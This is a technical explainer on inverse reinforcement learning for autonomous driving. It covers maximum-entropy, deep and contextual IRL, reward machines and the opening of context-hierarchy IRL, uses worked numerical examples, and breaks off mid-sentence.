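# Scaling inverse reinforcement learning to complex reward functions for autonomous driving

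## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why use it for driving?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function gives each situation or action a number, which is higher for what the person being recorded seems to want. In autonomous driving, the recordings show an expert driving and are called demonstrations. Engineers use the inferred reward to train a car's driving software or to rank the motions its planner proposes.

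Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects a lot of it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem in the form that most later work uses, and driving became a test case within a few years.

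### A lane change as a decision problem

Most of this work describes driving as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions made under uncertainty. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that the right choice of state depends on the task. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough for software that drives a car through a city, they say, while a model of a racing car also needs to include its engine, tyres and suspension. If a car on a motorway has caught up with a slow lorry and may change lanes, the state must also include the surrounding vehicles, at least the lorry ahead and any car coming up on the left.

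The *actions* here are to stay in lane or to move over. The *transition* model gives the probability of each next state after the car acts, since the driver coming up on the left may or may not brake. The *reward* is a score for each step. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

An example with invented numbers shows how these parts interact. Each second behind the lorry gives a reward of 0.2, the second spent changing lanes gives −1, and every second at free speed afterwards gives 1. Staying behind the lorry is then worth 0.2/(1 − γ) in total, and overtaking is worth −1 + γ/(1 − γ). The best policy is to overtake if γ is above 0.6 and to stay behind the lorry forever if γ is below 0.6. For example, staying is worth 2 and overtaking 8 when γ = 0.9, but 0.4 and 0 when γ = 0.5.

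In general the best policy comes from solving Bellman's equation, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present as the common basis of IRL and a neighbouring branch of econometrics:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The value V of a state is the highest sum of immediate reward and expected discounted value of the next state that any available action can give. Because each state's value depends on the values of other states, a computer typically finds V by updating every state's value repeatedly until the values converge.

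### Copying the driver, or asking what the driver was after

The traditional way to create a driving policy is to write rules. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) gives the usual objection that nobody can prepare a rule for every situation on the road. Several forms of learning offer a way around this problem.

Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to learn from an expert. It treats each recorded moment as a labelled example and trains a model to output the action that the expert took in that state, without using a reward. In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) discuss a well-known behaviour cloning system that maps camera images to steering angles. They object that it needs a lot of data from many scenarios and may still fail in a scenario unlike those in its training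 set.

Reinforcement learning on a given reward needs no expert. It works very well when the reward is undisputed, as in chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. But for driving, somebody has to supply the reward first. Gammelli and colleagues add that rewards in real tasks are often sparse, delayed or noisy, which makes it hard to tell which action produced them.

IRL falls between these two approaches. Like cloning, it learns from demonstrations, but it extracts a reward from them and leaves the policy to a planner or to reinforcement learning. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the difference as asking how an expert solves a task versus why the expert behaves that way. The hope is that the expert's reasons transfer better to new situations than the expert's actions do. For example, a driver who values a safe gap keeps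 one on every road, though the pedal movements required differ each time.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives some evidence for this. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with rewards hidden in a few regions, its method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. Several methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. The setting favoured IRL, because the true reward was a weighted sum of region features that the method already had. Transfer is also not guaranteed, because more than one reward can explain the same driving, and those rewards may lead to different driving on a new road.

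### Why the reward is hard to write by hand

If engineers wrote the reward by hand, they would not need demonstrations. For highway driving, Abbeel and Ng say this reward would have to include a safe following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. Each item must also be weighted against the others. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can both drive, but neither believed he could specify those weights with confidence. They report that in practice engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right.

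Badly chosen reward values can make a car reckless or too cautious. Suppose the reward function subtracts 100 points for a crash and adds 1 for each second saved. A car that maximises this reward will accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash to save anything over a second. If the crash penalty is a million points instead, the same car may never pull out of a side road, because its estimate of the crash risk is never quite zero.

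Surveys suggest that researchers have mostly put up with the difficulty of designing a reward. According to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021), the usual reward is a weighted sum of terms, with collisions representing safety and speed representing efficiency, and the balance between the terms is hard to find and affects how the trained policy drives. The survey also notes that human drivers change their objectives with the circumstances, which a single set of weights cannot express. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a good reward also depends on region, weather and road type. Avoiding reinforcement learning does not help much. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) treats reward design as equivalent to designing the cost functions of conventional planners, so the same weights must still be chosen.

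Comfort, for example, is harder to specify than it looks. A common approach treats the most comfortable path as the one with the least jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. But Sharifzadeh and colleagues cite experiments on Japanese highways in which human lane changes did not fit a single minimum-jerk manoeuvre, and the experimenters needed a two-stage model.

More recent work has an AI system write the reward function. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) uses a code-writing agent to produce the reward terms and judges a reward by how often the trained policy completes its task. This saves labour, but success rate is a poor measure of comfort or courtesy, so those still depend on which terms the code includes.

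### Early answers: optimality and feature matching

Ng and Russell began by asking which rewards would make an observed policy optimal. Write the reward as a list R with one number per state, and let P<sub>π</sub> and P<sub>a</sub> be the tables of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and under some other action a. The expert's policy is optimal if no single departure from it leads to better expected value, which comes to

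$$(P_\pi-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The inverse matrix turns rewards into long-run values, and the bracket before it compares where the two choices lead. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the condition from Bellman's equation. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition, as do many others, so Ng and Russell added a preference for rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find such a reward.

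Abbeel and Ng changed the goal. They gave up on recovering the true reward and asked only for a policy that performs as well as the expert. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where a feature is a measured property of a state or trajectory such as the current lane or the distance to the car ahead. The value of a policy then equals w·μ(π), with

$$\mu(\pi)=E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\varphi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

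as the discounted total of each feature that the policy is expected to collect. If μ(π) lies within a distance ε of the expert's own totals, the two policies differ in value by at most ε, *whatever* the true weights are, so long as the weight vector has length at most 1. Matching features is enough. The algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is small.

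They tested the method on a simulated highway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could take one of three lanes or drive on the verge at either side. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The method reproduced each style recognisably. It gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice driver, and the learned policy almost never crashed. The weight for the nasty driver was +0.234, and the collision feature averaged 0.133 under the learned policy, compared with 0.117 in the demonstration.

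The match was looser elsewhere. The nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the learned policy. The researchers also picked the final policy for each style by looking at the candidates, and they had no true reward to score against, so the result is qualitative. Still, two minutes of driving was enough to distinguish a careful driver from a malicious one.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

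In feature matching, many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng offered no principle for choosing among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among all those that match the demonstrated features. This choice spreads probability as evenly as the match allows, without adding preferences that the data don't require.

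The mathematics is short. Let ζ be a trajectory, f<sub>ζ</sub> its feature counts summed along the way, and f̃ the average counts in the demonstrations. The task is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) while keeping Σ P(ζ) f<sub>ζ</sub> = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, with θ for those on the features, and set the derivative for each P(ζ) to zero. The result is that log P(ζ) equals θ·f<sub>ζ</sub> plus a constant, or

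$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

The multipliers θ act as reward weights, and θ·f<sub>ζ</sub> is the total reward of trajectory ζ. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7. A driver who sometimes chooses the second-best trajectory, as real people do, no longer contradicts the model.

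To fit θ, maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). Differentiating log Z gives the feature counts that the model itself expects, so

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta .$$

The gradient is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts expected under the current model. If the experts brake hard less often than the model predicts, the weight on hard braking goes down. Learning stops when the two sets of counts match. If the MDP's transitions are deterministic, L has no local maxima below the global one, so gradient ascent won't get stuck at a worse solution. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

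The lorry example now includes a car approaching in the left lane. There are two features, progress gained and cut-ins (forcing the other driver to brake), with current weights of +1 and −1.

| Manoeuvre | Progress | Cut-ins | Total reward | Probability | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move over at once | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Wait for a gap, then move over | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
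| Stay behind the lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The probabilities are e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, each divided by their sum, 11.11. They give an expected 2.24 units of progress and 0.67 cut-ins. The recorded driver waited for a gap, making 1 unit of progress with no cut-in. The gradient is therefore 1 − 2.24 = −1.24 for progress and 0 − 0.67 = −0.67 for cut-ins. A step of one tenth of the gradient moves the weights to 0.88 and −1.07, which give the last column.

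Waiting has become more likely, as it should. Staying behind the lorry has also become more likely, even though the driver did not do this, because it also involves little progress and no cut-in. A reward learned from one manoeuvre therefore affects others too, which can be helpful or harmful.

But a single demonstration isn't enough to determine the weights. Further gradient steps would keep increasing their magnitude, pushing the probability of waiting towards 1. Suppose instead that 100 recorded drivers split 30, 50 and 20 across the three rows. The gradient is then zero at weights of about 0.92 and −2.34, where the model assigns the rows probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

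Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi routes around Pittsburgh, using GPS traces from 25 drivers that covered over 100,000 miles and a road network of more than 300,000 segments. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier IRL method. The gain was modest, and the experiment covered only which streets to take, not steering or other traffic.

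### Deep IRL and the inner loop

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a fixed weight on distance cannot reflect that ten metres to the car ahead is comfortable in a queue but dangerous at motorway speed. Engineers can get round this by adding features by hand. Sharifzadeh and colleagues divided the readings of 13 simulated distance sensors into 16 bins each, which made 208 binary features. They found that the learned weights did not change linearly with distance, a pattern that a single weight on each raw distance could not have represented.

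Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, an approach now known as deep IRL. The maximum-entropy model carries over almost unchanged. The gradient splits in two by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\big(\mu_D-E[\mu]\big)\cdot\frac{\partial r}{\partial\theta}$$

Here μ<sub>D</sub> counts how often the experts visited each state, E[μ] is how often the model expects to visit it, and the last factor is the ordinary derivative of the network's output, which backpropagation supplies. Each round of training runs as follows:

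1. The network computes a reward for every state from its features.
2. A planning algorithm solves the MDP for that reward and returns a policy.
3. The program follows the policy forward from the start and adds up the expected visits to each state.
4. It subtracts these from the experts' visits and passes the difference back through the network as the error signal.

The tests used small artificial worlds and demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In one world, a cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise, so a single cell's colour revealed little about the reward. The network recovered this pattern accurately, while the linear version could not, and a rival method based on Gaussian processes (a statistical way of interpolating between examples) needed more demonstrations. On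 an older, smoother benchmark, the rival did well with few demonstrations, while the network, which is more flexible, needed more to catch up.

It still leaves most of the computation, which is in steps 2 and 3. These steps form the inner loop, the planning problem that IRL solves again each time it changes the reward. Listing every possible trajectory is impractical because their number grows exponentially with the length of the drive. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this with an algorithm that works backwards from the end states and then forwards from the start, but it still has to visit every state. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one sweep of a standard solver is proportional to the number of actions times the *square* of the number of states. The number of states also grows quickly as more quantities are included. Six continuous quantities, such as the positions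 and speeds of two cars, produce about 16 billion states at 50 values each.

Sharifzadeh and colleagues grouped sensor readings into bins, but even these allow 2<sup>52</sup> combinations. They kept the reward as a weighted sum of features and trained a neural network to estimate the value of each action instead of planning exactly. After six rounds of IRL with 3,000 inner iterations each, the simulated car avoided every obstacle in their tests. The simulation had three lanes, at most two other cars ahead and no acceleration.

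The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, which used a model with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips to learn route preferences. They report that it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But a route planner chooses among roads on a fixed map, whereas a car in traffic has to plan around nearby vehicles whose positions and speeds keep changing. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues reduced computation by comparing each trip with a limited set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones, and methods for driving in traffic have since built on this idea.

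## Why does one reward function not fit all traffic situations?

IRL with a single reward function assumes that one set of preferences explains all the demonstrations. This assumption fails if the demonstrations come from places with different traffic rules. Left-hand and right-hand driving are the simplest example, because each rule is clear and the two contradict each other.

Suppose that on a two-lane road, drivers in Britain spend 95% of their time in the left lane and the rest overtaking, and that drivers in France do the reverse. The reward has one feature for each lane, with weights θ<sub>L</sub> and θ<sub>R</sub>. Maximum-entropy IRL adjusts the weights until the model spends as much time in each lane as the recorded drivers did, which gives

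$$\theta_L-\theta_R=\ln\frac{\text{share of time in the left lane}}{\text{share of time in the right lane}}.$$

| Training data | Time in left lane | θ<sub>L</sub> − θ<sub>R</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| British only | 95% | 2.94 |
| French only | 5% | −2.94 |
| Half British, half French | 50% | 0 |
| One fifth British, four fifths French | 23% | −1.21 |

With equal amounts of left-hand and right-hand driving data, the learned reward assigns both lanes the same value, so the car favors neither side in either country. With the uneven mixture, the model drives on the right 77% of the time, even in Britain. Recording more data in the same proportions does not help. The weights are already the best fit to the pooled data, so the problem is not a training error.

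A different choice of features can make the result worse. Suppose the reward depends on the car's distance from the centre line and the square of that distance, and drivers keep 1.75 metres to one side or the other. The average position in the pooled data is the centre line. The maximum-entropy model becomes a bell curve around that average, so the reward is highest in the middle of the road, even though nobody drove there.

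*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) used a simulated three-lane highway on which the car should drive as fast as possible, up to three times the speed of other traffic, but only up to twice that speed when a police car is within two car lengths. The features give the learner all the information it needs, including the car's speed and its distance from police cars. But a weighted sum of these features cannot express the rule, just as a fixed weight on distance cannot suit both a queue and a motorway. The linear methods did worse than two methods based on Gaussian processes, which can let the value of speed depend on how near the police are.

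Hand-written rewards have the same problem. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found none that adapted to the wider driving context. Some switched between values under particular conditions, but this becomes unwieldy as the conditions multiply.

### Where context can enter the reward

Context here means the circumstances that change which behaviour is right, such as the country or an intended turn. Researchers give the learner this context in three main ways.

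One option is to learn a separate reward for each situation. This solves the lane example, since the British and French recordings never mix. But somebody has to define the situations and sort the recordings, and the car has to recognise which situation it is in. Each reward is also learned only from its own share of the data, so French recordings of safe gaps don't improve the reward used in Britain.

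Another approach is to learn one reward r(s, c) that takes the context c as an input alongside the state s. Adding a feature for "Britain" to a weighted sum does not affect which lane has the higher reward, because it changes the reward of both lanes by the same amount. The reward needs features for combinations, such as "left lane and Britain", or a neural network that can learn the combinations.

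The last is to learn a function that reads the context and outputs reward weights, so that

$$r(s,c)=w(c)\cdot\varphi(s).$$

This is a special case of r(s, c) with practical advantages. Once the context is known, the reward is an ordinary weighted sum, so engineers can keep a planner built for weighted sums and inspect the weights. If the function from context to weights is smooth, similar contexts get similar weights, so in a new context the car can use weights close to those learned for similar ones.

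### From one reward per road type to one per planning cycle

A series of studies from Volkswagen and the Technical University of Darmstadt moved from learning separate rewards to predicting reward weights. They all use the same kind of planner, which samples accelerations and steering angles on a graphics processor to build thousands of candidate trajectories in each planning cycle, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops. The planner scores each candidate with a weighted sum of features, and the car follows the highest-scoring one that meets the safety constraints. IRL also uses these candidates instead of solving a planning problem, so training takes much less computation.

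In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) began with linear rewards over 12 features, including speed, acceleration, jerk, distance from the lane centre and the kerb, and areas such as zebra crossings. They recorded a human driver in a prototype car with no other moving traffic. Each planning cycle had about 4,000 candidate paths. The one closest to the driver's actual path served as the demonstration, and maximum-entropy IRL adjusted the reward to make it more probable.

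They learned one reward for straight roads and another for curvy ones. Training started from random weights or from weights a planning expert had tuned by hand. On separate test stretches, they measured how far the planner's best trajectory lay from the human's path. These tests were open-loop because the playback returned the car to the human's path after every planning cycle.

Learning from random weights cut the mean distance by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curvy ones. Starting from the expert's weights cut it by 22% and 4%. The results support the claim to beat manual tuning on straight roads, but only barely on curves. The comparison also favours the learned rewards, because the expert had tuned a single reward for driving in general. Some of the gain may come from having a separate reward for each road type, which an expert could also have tuned.

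In a city, the right weights change from one moment to the next. Keeping to the lane centre matters on a straight road, for instance, while a sharp bend calls for some deviation. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style Encoder*, trained a neural network to predict new weights for every planning cycle, now for 15 features:

$$\theta_{k+1}=g(f_k,a_k).$$

Here f<sub>k</sub> holds the features of all candidate trajectories in cycle k, and a<sub>k</sub> holds their steering and acceleration. The candidates indirectly reflect the car's situation, so the network needs no separate description of it. Near a sharp bend, for example, many candidates run close to the kerb. Training backpropagates the usual difference between demonstrated and expected features through the network. While driving, the planner averages the last few predicted weights to prevent sudden changes.

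The data came from three drives around streets in central Hamburg, which the researchers divided into training and test stretches. Each stretch fell into one of four situations: sharp turns, traffic lights with a turn, traffic lights without one, and plain lane following. The system again ignored how other road users would move. The researchers compared the network with a single linear reward, a separate linear reward for each situation with the labels supplied, and a mixture of rewards found by clustering the demonstrations.

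Over the training data, the network reduced the expected distance from the human's path by 78%, compared with 74% for the clustered rewards and 60% for the single one. The test results were more mixed:

| Test situation | Network against clustered rewards | Network against a labelled reward per situation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp turns | 21% closer to the human | About equal |
| Traffic lights with a turn | 21% closer | About equal |
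| Traffic lights without a turn | About equal | 13% closer |
| Lane following | Further away | Further away |

The main result is that the network roughly matched the labelled rewards without needing labels. It was weaker on the easiest task, lane following, where Rosbach and colleagues found that its predicted weights still varied a lot. They suggest that this variation is why simpler rewards do better there. They also suspect that the separate linear reward was overfitted to straight roads. The tests covered only 187 to 232 planning cycles per situation, all from one small part of one city.

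Weights that change in every cycle cause another problem. A lane change takes several seconds, and a car whose priorities shift halfway through may abandon it. Rosbach, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Planning on the fast lane*, addressed this with attention, a technique in which a network learns how much weight to give each of its inputs. One attention network gives most weight to the candidates that resemble the demonstrations and compresses them into a short description of the situation. A second looks at the last ten descriptions and mixes the last ten reward functions:

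$$R^{(t+1)}=\sum_h w_h R^{(h)},$$

where the w<sub>h</sub> add up to 1. If the task stays the same, the mixture can stay stable. If the task suddenly changes, the network can put nearly all the weight on the latest reward.

This time the demonstrations came from a planner driving in a simulator rather than from a human. The planner used a hand-tuned reward and an extra selection step, and it drove around a multi-lane oval for one hour, or about 17,000 planning cycles. Its target speed was 70 km/h, and it had to reach checkpoints on alternating sides of the track, halt at stop signs and pass up to 15 vehicles moving at 25 to 35 km/h. The researchers then removed the selection step and tested whether learned rewards alone could reproduce the driving.

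| Method | Trainable parameters | Mean distance of best trajectory from demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| One linear reward | 15 | 0.116 |
| Smaller convolutional network | 18.7 million | 0.096 |
| Network design from *Driving Style Encoder* | 22.6 million | 0.088 |
| Attention over candidates and time | 4.55 million | 0.086 |
| The same, also trained to attend to candidates near the demonstration | 4.55 million | 0.081 |

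Most of the improvement came from letting the weights depend on the situation. Replacing the single linear reward with the older network cut the distance by 24%, and the best attention model cut it by a further 8%. The clearer benefit of attention was a smaller model, with about a fifth of the parameters. The distances were measured in playback, so they cannot show whether steadier weights produce steadier driving. For closed-loop driving, Rosbach and colleagues provide a video, which is encouraging but does not give a collision rate. In it, the car completes the task and passes other vehicles without a separate collision check.

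### Contextual IRL

The Volkswagen networks infer the situation from data, and their mapping from situation to weights is hard to analyse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) studies a simpler case that allows mathematical guarantees. The learner knows the context, which stays fixed for the whole drive, and the reward weights are a linear function of it.

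The context c is a list of d non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and φ(s) is a list of k features. A table W with d rows and k columns connects them:

$$R_c(s)=c^{\top}W\varphi(s).$$

Each row of W holds the reward weights for one pure context, and a mixed context gets a weighted average of the rows. W has only d × k numbers to learn, however many mixtures occur.

Belogolovsky and colleagues illustrate the role of context with an ambulance, which puts speed first and may leave the road as long as it hits nothing, and a bus, which avoids both collisions and driving off the road. Their driving simulator has a three-lane highway with one slower car ahead. When that car leaves the screen, a new one appears in a random lane. The learner's car chooses one of three speeds at the start and then only steers, on or off the road. The three features are speed, a collision feature (0 in a crash and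 0.5 otherwise) and a road feature (0.5 on the road and 0 off it).

Before scaling, the true W in one of their experiments includes the rows (−1, 0.75, 0.75) and (0.75, 1, −0.75). The rows have no names, but the first would suit the bus and the second the ambulance. The remaining row rewards crashing, so the aim was evidently variety rather than realism. The table below applies the bus and ambulance rows to three short drives with invented speeds.

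| Drive | Features (speed, collision, road) | Bus | Ambulance | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly along the road | (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.550 | 0.275 | 0.413 |
| Fast, passing on the verge | (0.8, 0.5, 0) | −0.425 | 1.100 | 0.338 |
| Fast, hitting the other car | (0.8, 0, 0.5) | −0.425 | 0.225 | −0.100 |

The bus stays on the road and the ambulance takes the verge. A vehicle whose context is half bus and half ambulance has weights (−0.125, 0.875, 0). Its reward depends mainly on not crashing, and the slow drive on the road is narrowly the best choice. As the ambulance share rises, the reward changes gradually, but the best choice switches from the road to the verge at about 54%.

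Behaviour cloning has to learn this sudden flip from examples, whereas contextual IRL only has to learn the gradual change in weights, and the planner then produces the flip. Belogolovsky and colleagues give this as a reason cloning performed poorly on new contexts in their medical experiments.

To learn W, they minimise the average gap between the learner and the expert, as measured by the learner's current reward:

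$$\text{Loss}(W)=E_c\big[c^{\top}W(\hat\mu_c-\mu_c^{*})\big].$$

μ̂<sub>c</sub> is the list of discounted feature totals for the best policy under the current W, and μ*<sub>c</sub> is the same list for the expert. The loss is never negative, because no policy can score higher than the best one under W. If the loss is zero, the expert's driving is optimal under W in every context. As with Ng and Russell's condition, a W of all zeros would also satisfy this, so the basic algorithm rescales W to length 1 after every update.

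The loss is convex, meaning that it has no local minimum worse than the global one. It has kinks where the best policy changes, so ordinary gradients don't always exist, but the product of c and (μ̂<sub>c</sub> − μ*<sub>c</sub>) gives a valid direction for the update. Suppose the learner wrongly uses the bus weights for an ambulance. It drives slowly along the road, while the expert passes on the verge. If each drive counts as a single step, the difference in features is

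$$(0.2,\,0.5,\,0.5)-(0.8,\,0.5,\,0)=(-0.6,\,0,\,0.5).$$

Subtracting half of this from the ambulance row changes it from (−1, 0.75, 0.75) to (−0.7, 0.75, 0.5). The slow drive's lead over the verge shrinks from 0.975 to 0.67, and it disappears after four such steps if we ignore the rescaling. The bus row doesn't change. If the context had been half and half, each row would have received half of the correction.

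Belogolovsky and colleagues compare four algorithms:

- Projected subgradient descent makes the update just described. Its error bound after T steps is proportional to √(dk/T).
- Exponential weights multiplies each entry of W by a correction factor. Its bound is proportional to √(log(dk)/T), which is better for large tables, but it requires non-negative entries that add up to 1.
- Evolution strategies try small random changes to W and move in the direction that lowers the loss.
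- The ellipsoid method keeps a region that must contain the true W and uses each new demonstration to cut it in half. It needs an expert who watches the learner and steps in when it drives badly.

In theory, the ellipsoid method needs few demonstrations. In the driving simulator, however, subgradient descent and evolution strategies needed fewer, partly because they could reuse old ones. All the methods eventually came close to the expert's performance on 80 contexts absent from training. In a separate comparison without the ellipsoid method, 40-step recordings worked about as well as complete knowledge of the expert's policy. The learned policies' actions sometimes differed from the expert's but still earned almost the same reward.

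They also tested treating context as part of the state instead. On a grid with only 12 cells, each iteration of an ordinary IRL method took longer as the number of contexts grew, because the planner had to solve one large problem covering all of them. Contextual IRL plans for one context at a time, so its running time stayed constant.

These driving results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The simulator had 1,531 states, the learner knew how the cars would move, and the expert's reward was linear in the context. That last assumption may not hold for real people. When Belogolovsky and colleagues predicted how doctors treated sepsis patients, the linear map matched 45% of the decisions, compared with 73% for behaviour cloning and 84% for contextual IRL with a neural network in place of the table. Drivers may be just as hard to fit with a linear map.

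### Calibrated features

In the bus and ambulance example, context changes what the driver wants, but often the driver wants the same thing and only the importance of a measurement changes. For example, a driver who values safety values it in both rain and sunshine, but a two-second gap is less safe on a wet road.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, build this distinction into the reward. They pass each feature φ<sub>i</sub> through a small neural network that also sees the whole state and returns an adjusted value, the calibrated feature:

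$$\varphi_i'(s)=\psi_i\big(\varphi_i(s),\,s\big),\qquad R(s)=\sum_i\theta_i\,\varphi_i'(s).$$

The main example is a robot arm near a stove. When the stove is off, distance from it doesn't matter, so the network should return the same value at every distance. When the stove is hot, the value should depend strongly on distance. The weights θ<sub>i</sub> express the person's priorities and do not change with the context, so the robot can learn the effect of heat once and reuse it for people with different priorities.

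The method learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations. To train a calibrated feature, the robot shows a person two states and asks which one better respects that feature. The person can also answer "equally". In a second round, the robot asks which state the person prefers overall, and these answers determine the weights.

The method was tested on a simulated arm at a table, not on driving. The arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness, and simulated users answered the preference questions. The method needed a tenth as many questions as the baselines to reach the same accuracy, and it was up to 15% more accurate with only five to ten questions. These gains apply to learning each new set of priorities, after every method had already used 100 questions in the experiments where context affected one feature, or 300 where it affected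 all three. The advantage was smaller in the three-feature experiments.

Twelve people also taught the system their own preferences. Their ratings improved up to about 50 questions per feature and then levelled off. Only six shared a general view of how sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, and the other six held five different views. Drivers could similarly disagree about what should change when it rains.

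Applying the method to driving would first require suitable features and someone to judge pairs of traffic situations. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues say that the framework could use demonstrations instead, but they did not try this. They also report that the learned features sometimes kept varying when they should have been constant, for example when the stove was off. A car with that fault might brake for something irrelevant. In principle, a calibrated feature could also handle left-hand traffic by giving a high value to whichever lane is correct. But this reverses a preference, and the tests covered only changes in how much a feature mattered.

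### Reward machines

The correct reward can depend on what happened earlier in the drive. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a car in a residential area with priority roads and ordinary roads. On an ordinary road, the car must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection, while on a priority road it has right of way. It receives a reward of 1 if it reaches its destination having obeyed the rules, and 0 otherwise. The car's final position doesn't show whether it failed to stop at an earlier intersection, so a reward that depends only on the current state cannot express the task.

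A reward machine adds the missing memory through a finite set of internal states and rules for moving between them when certain events occur. Each move gives a reward. For the residential area, the internal states could include "on a priority road", "on an ordinary road", "has stopped" and "has broken a rule". *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that the reward again depends only on the present once the present includes the machine's state. Standard planning and reinforcement learning then work as before.

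*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* proposes encoding driving context with reward machines, which have an internal state and a reward for each context or manoeuvre. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a reward machine in the CARLA driving simulator to combine traffic rules with the goals of different stages of a manoeuvre. But engineers wrote that reward by hand, and the simulator gave the car the exact positions of surrounding vehicles.

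According to the review, someone has to define a reward machine's transitions, and it is easy to over-engineer the machine by dividing driving into too many specific cases. Combining contexts makes this worse by multiplying the cases. A machine that distinguishes two sides of the road, three intended directions at a junction and four kinds of weather needs 24 internal states. If each state has its own reward, engineers must write or learn 24 rewards, even though most of what makes driving good is the same in many of those states.

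## How does a context hierarchy divide a reward function into shared parts?

The 24 combinations of road side, intended direction and weather are built from only nine values. Gao, Hsu and Lee (2022), in *Context-Hierarchy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning one set of neural-network parameters for each value and building each combination's reward from the sets for its values. Recordings from Britain and France can then both improve the parts of the reward that the two countries share. The method, known as CHIRL, relies on engineers to specify which circumstances matter and how they depend on one another.

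### Labelled recordings and a graph of contexts

CHIRL starts from recorded demonstrations in which each step is labelled with a state, an action and a context. It cuts each recording wherever the context changes. For example, a recording of a British driver who follows a road, turns right at a junction and drives on is split into three pieces: lane following, a right turn and lane following again, all in left-hand traffic. CHIRL treats each piece as a separate demonstration with its own starting state.

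The engineers arrange the context variables in a context hierarchy, a directed graph without loops. For a junction, one node holds the traffic rule (left-hand or right-hand), and an arrow leads from it to a node for the driver's intention (turn left, go straight on or turn right). Choosing a value at each node along a path specifies one full context, such as "left-hand traffic, turn right". Variables on separate branches need not combine, so a branch for parking could have a node for the type of parking space and no node for the intended direction. Branches can also meet again at a shared node, unlike in a tree.

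Each node has its own network module, and each value of the node's variable has its own set of parameters for that module. The output of one module is the input of the next, so for the junction the reward is

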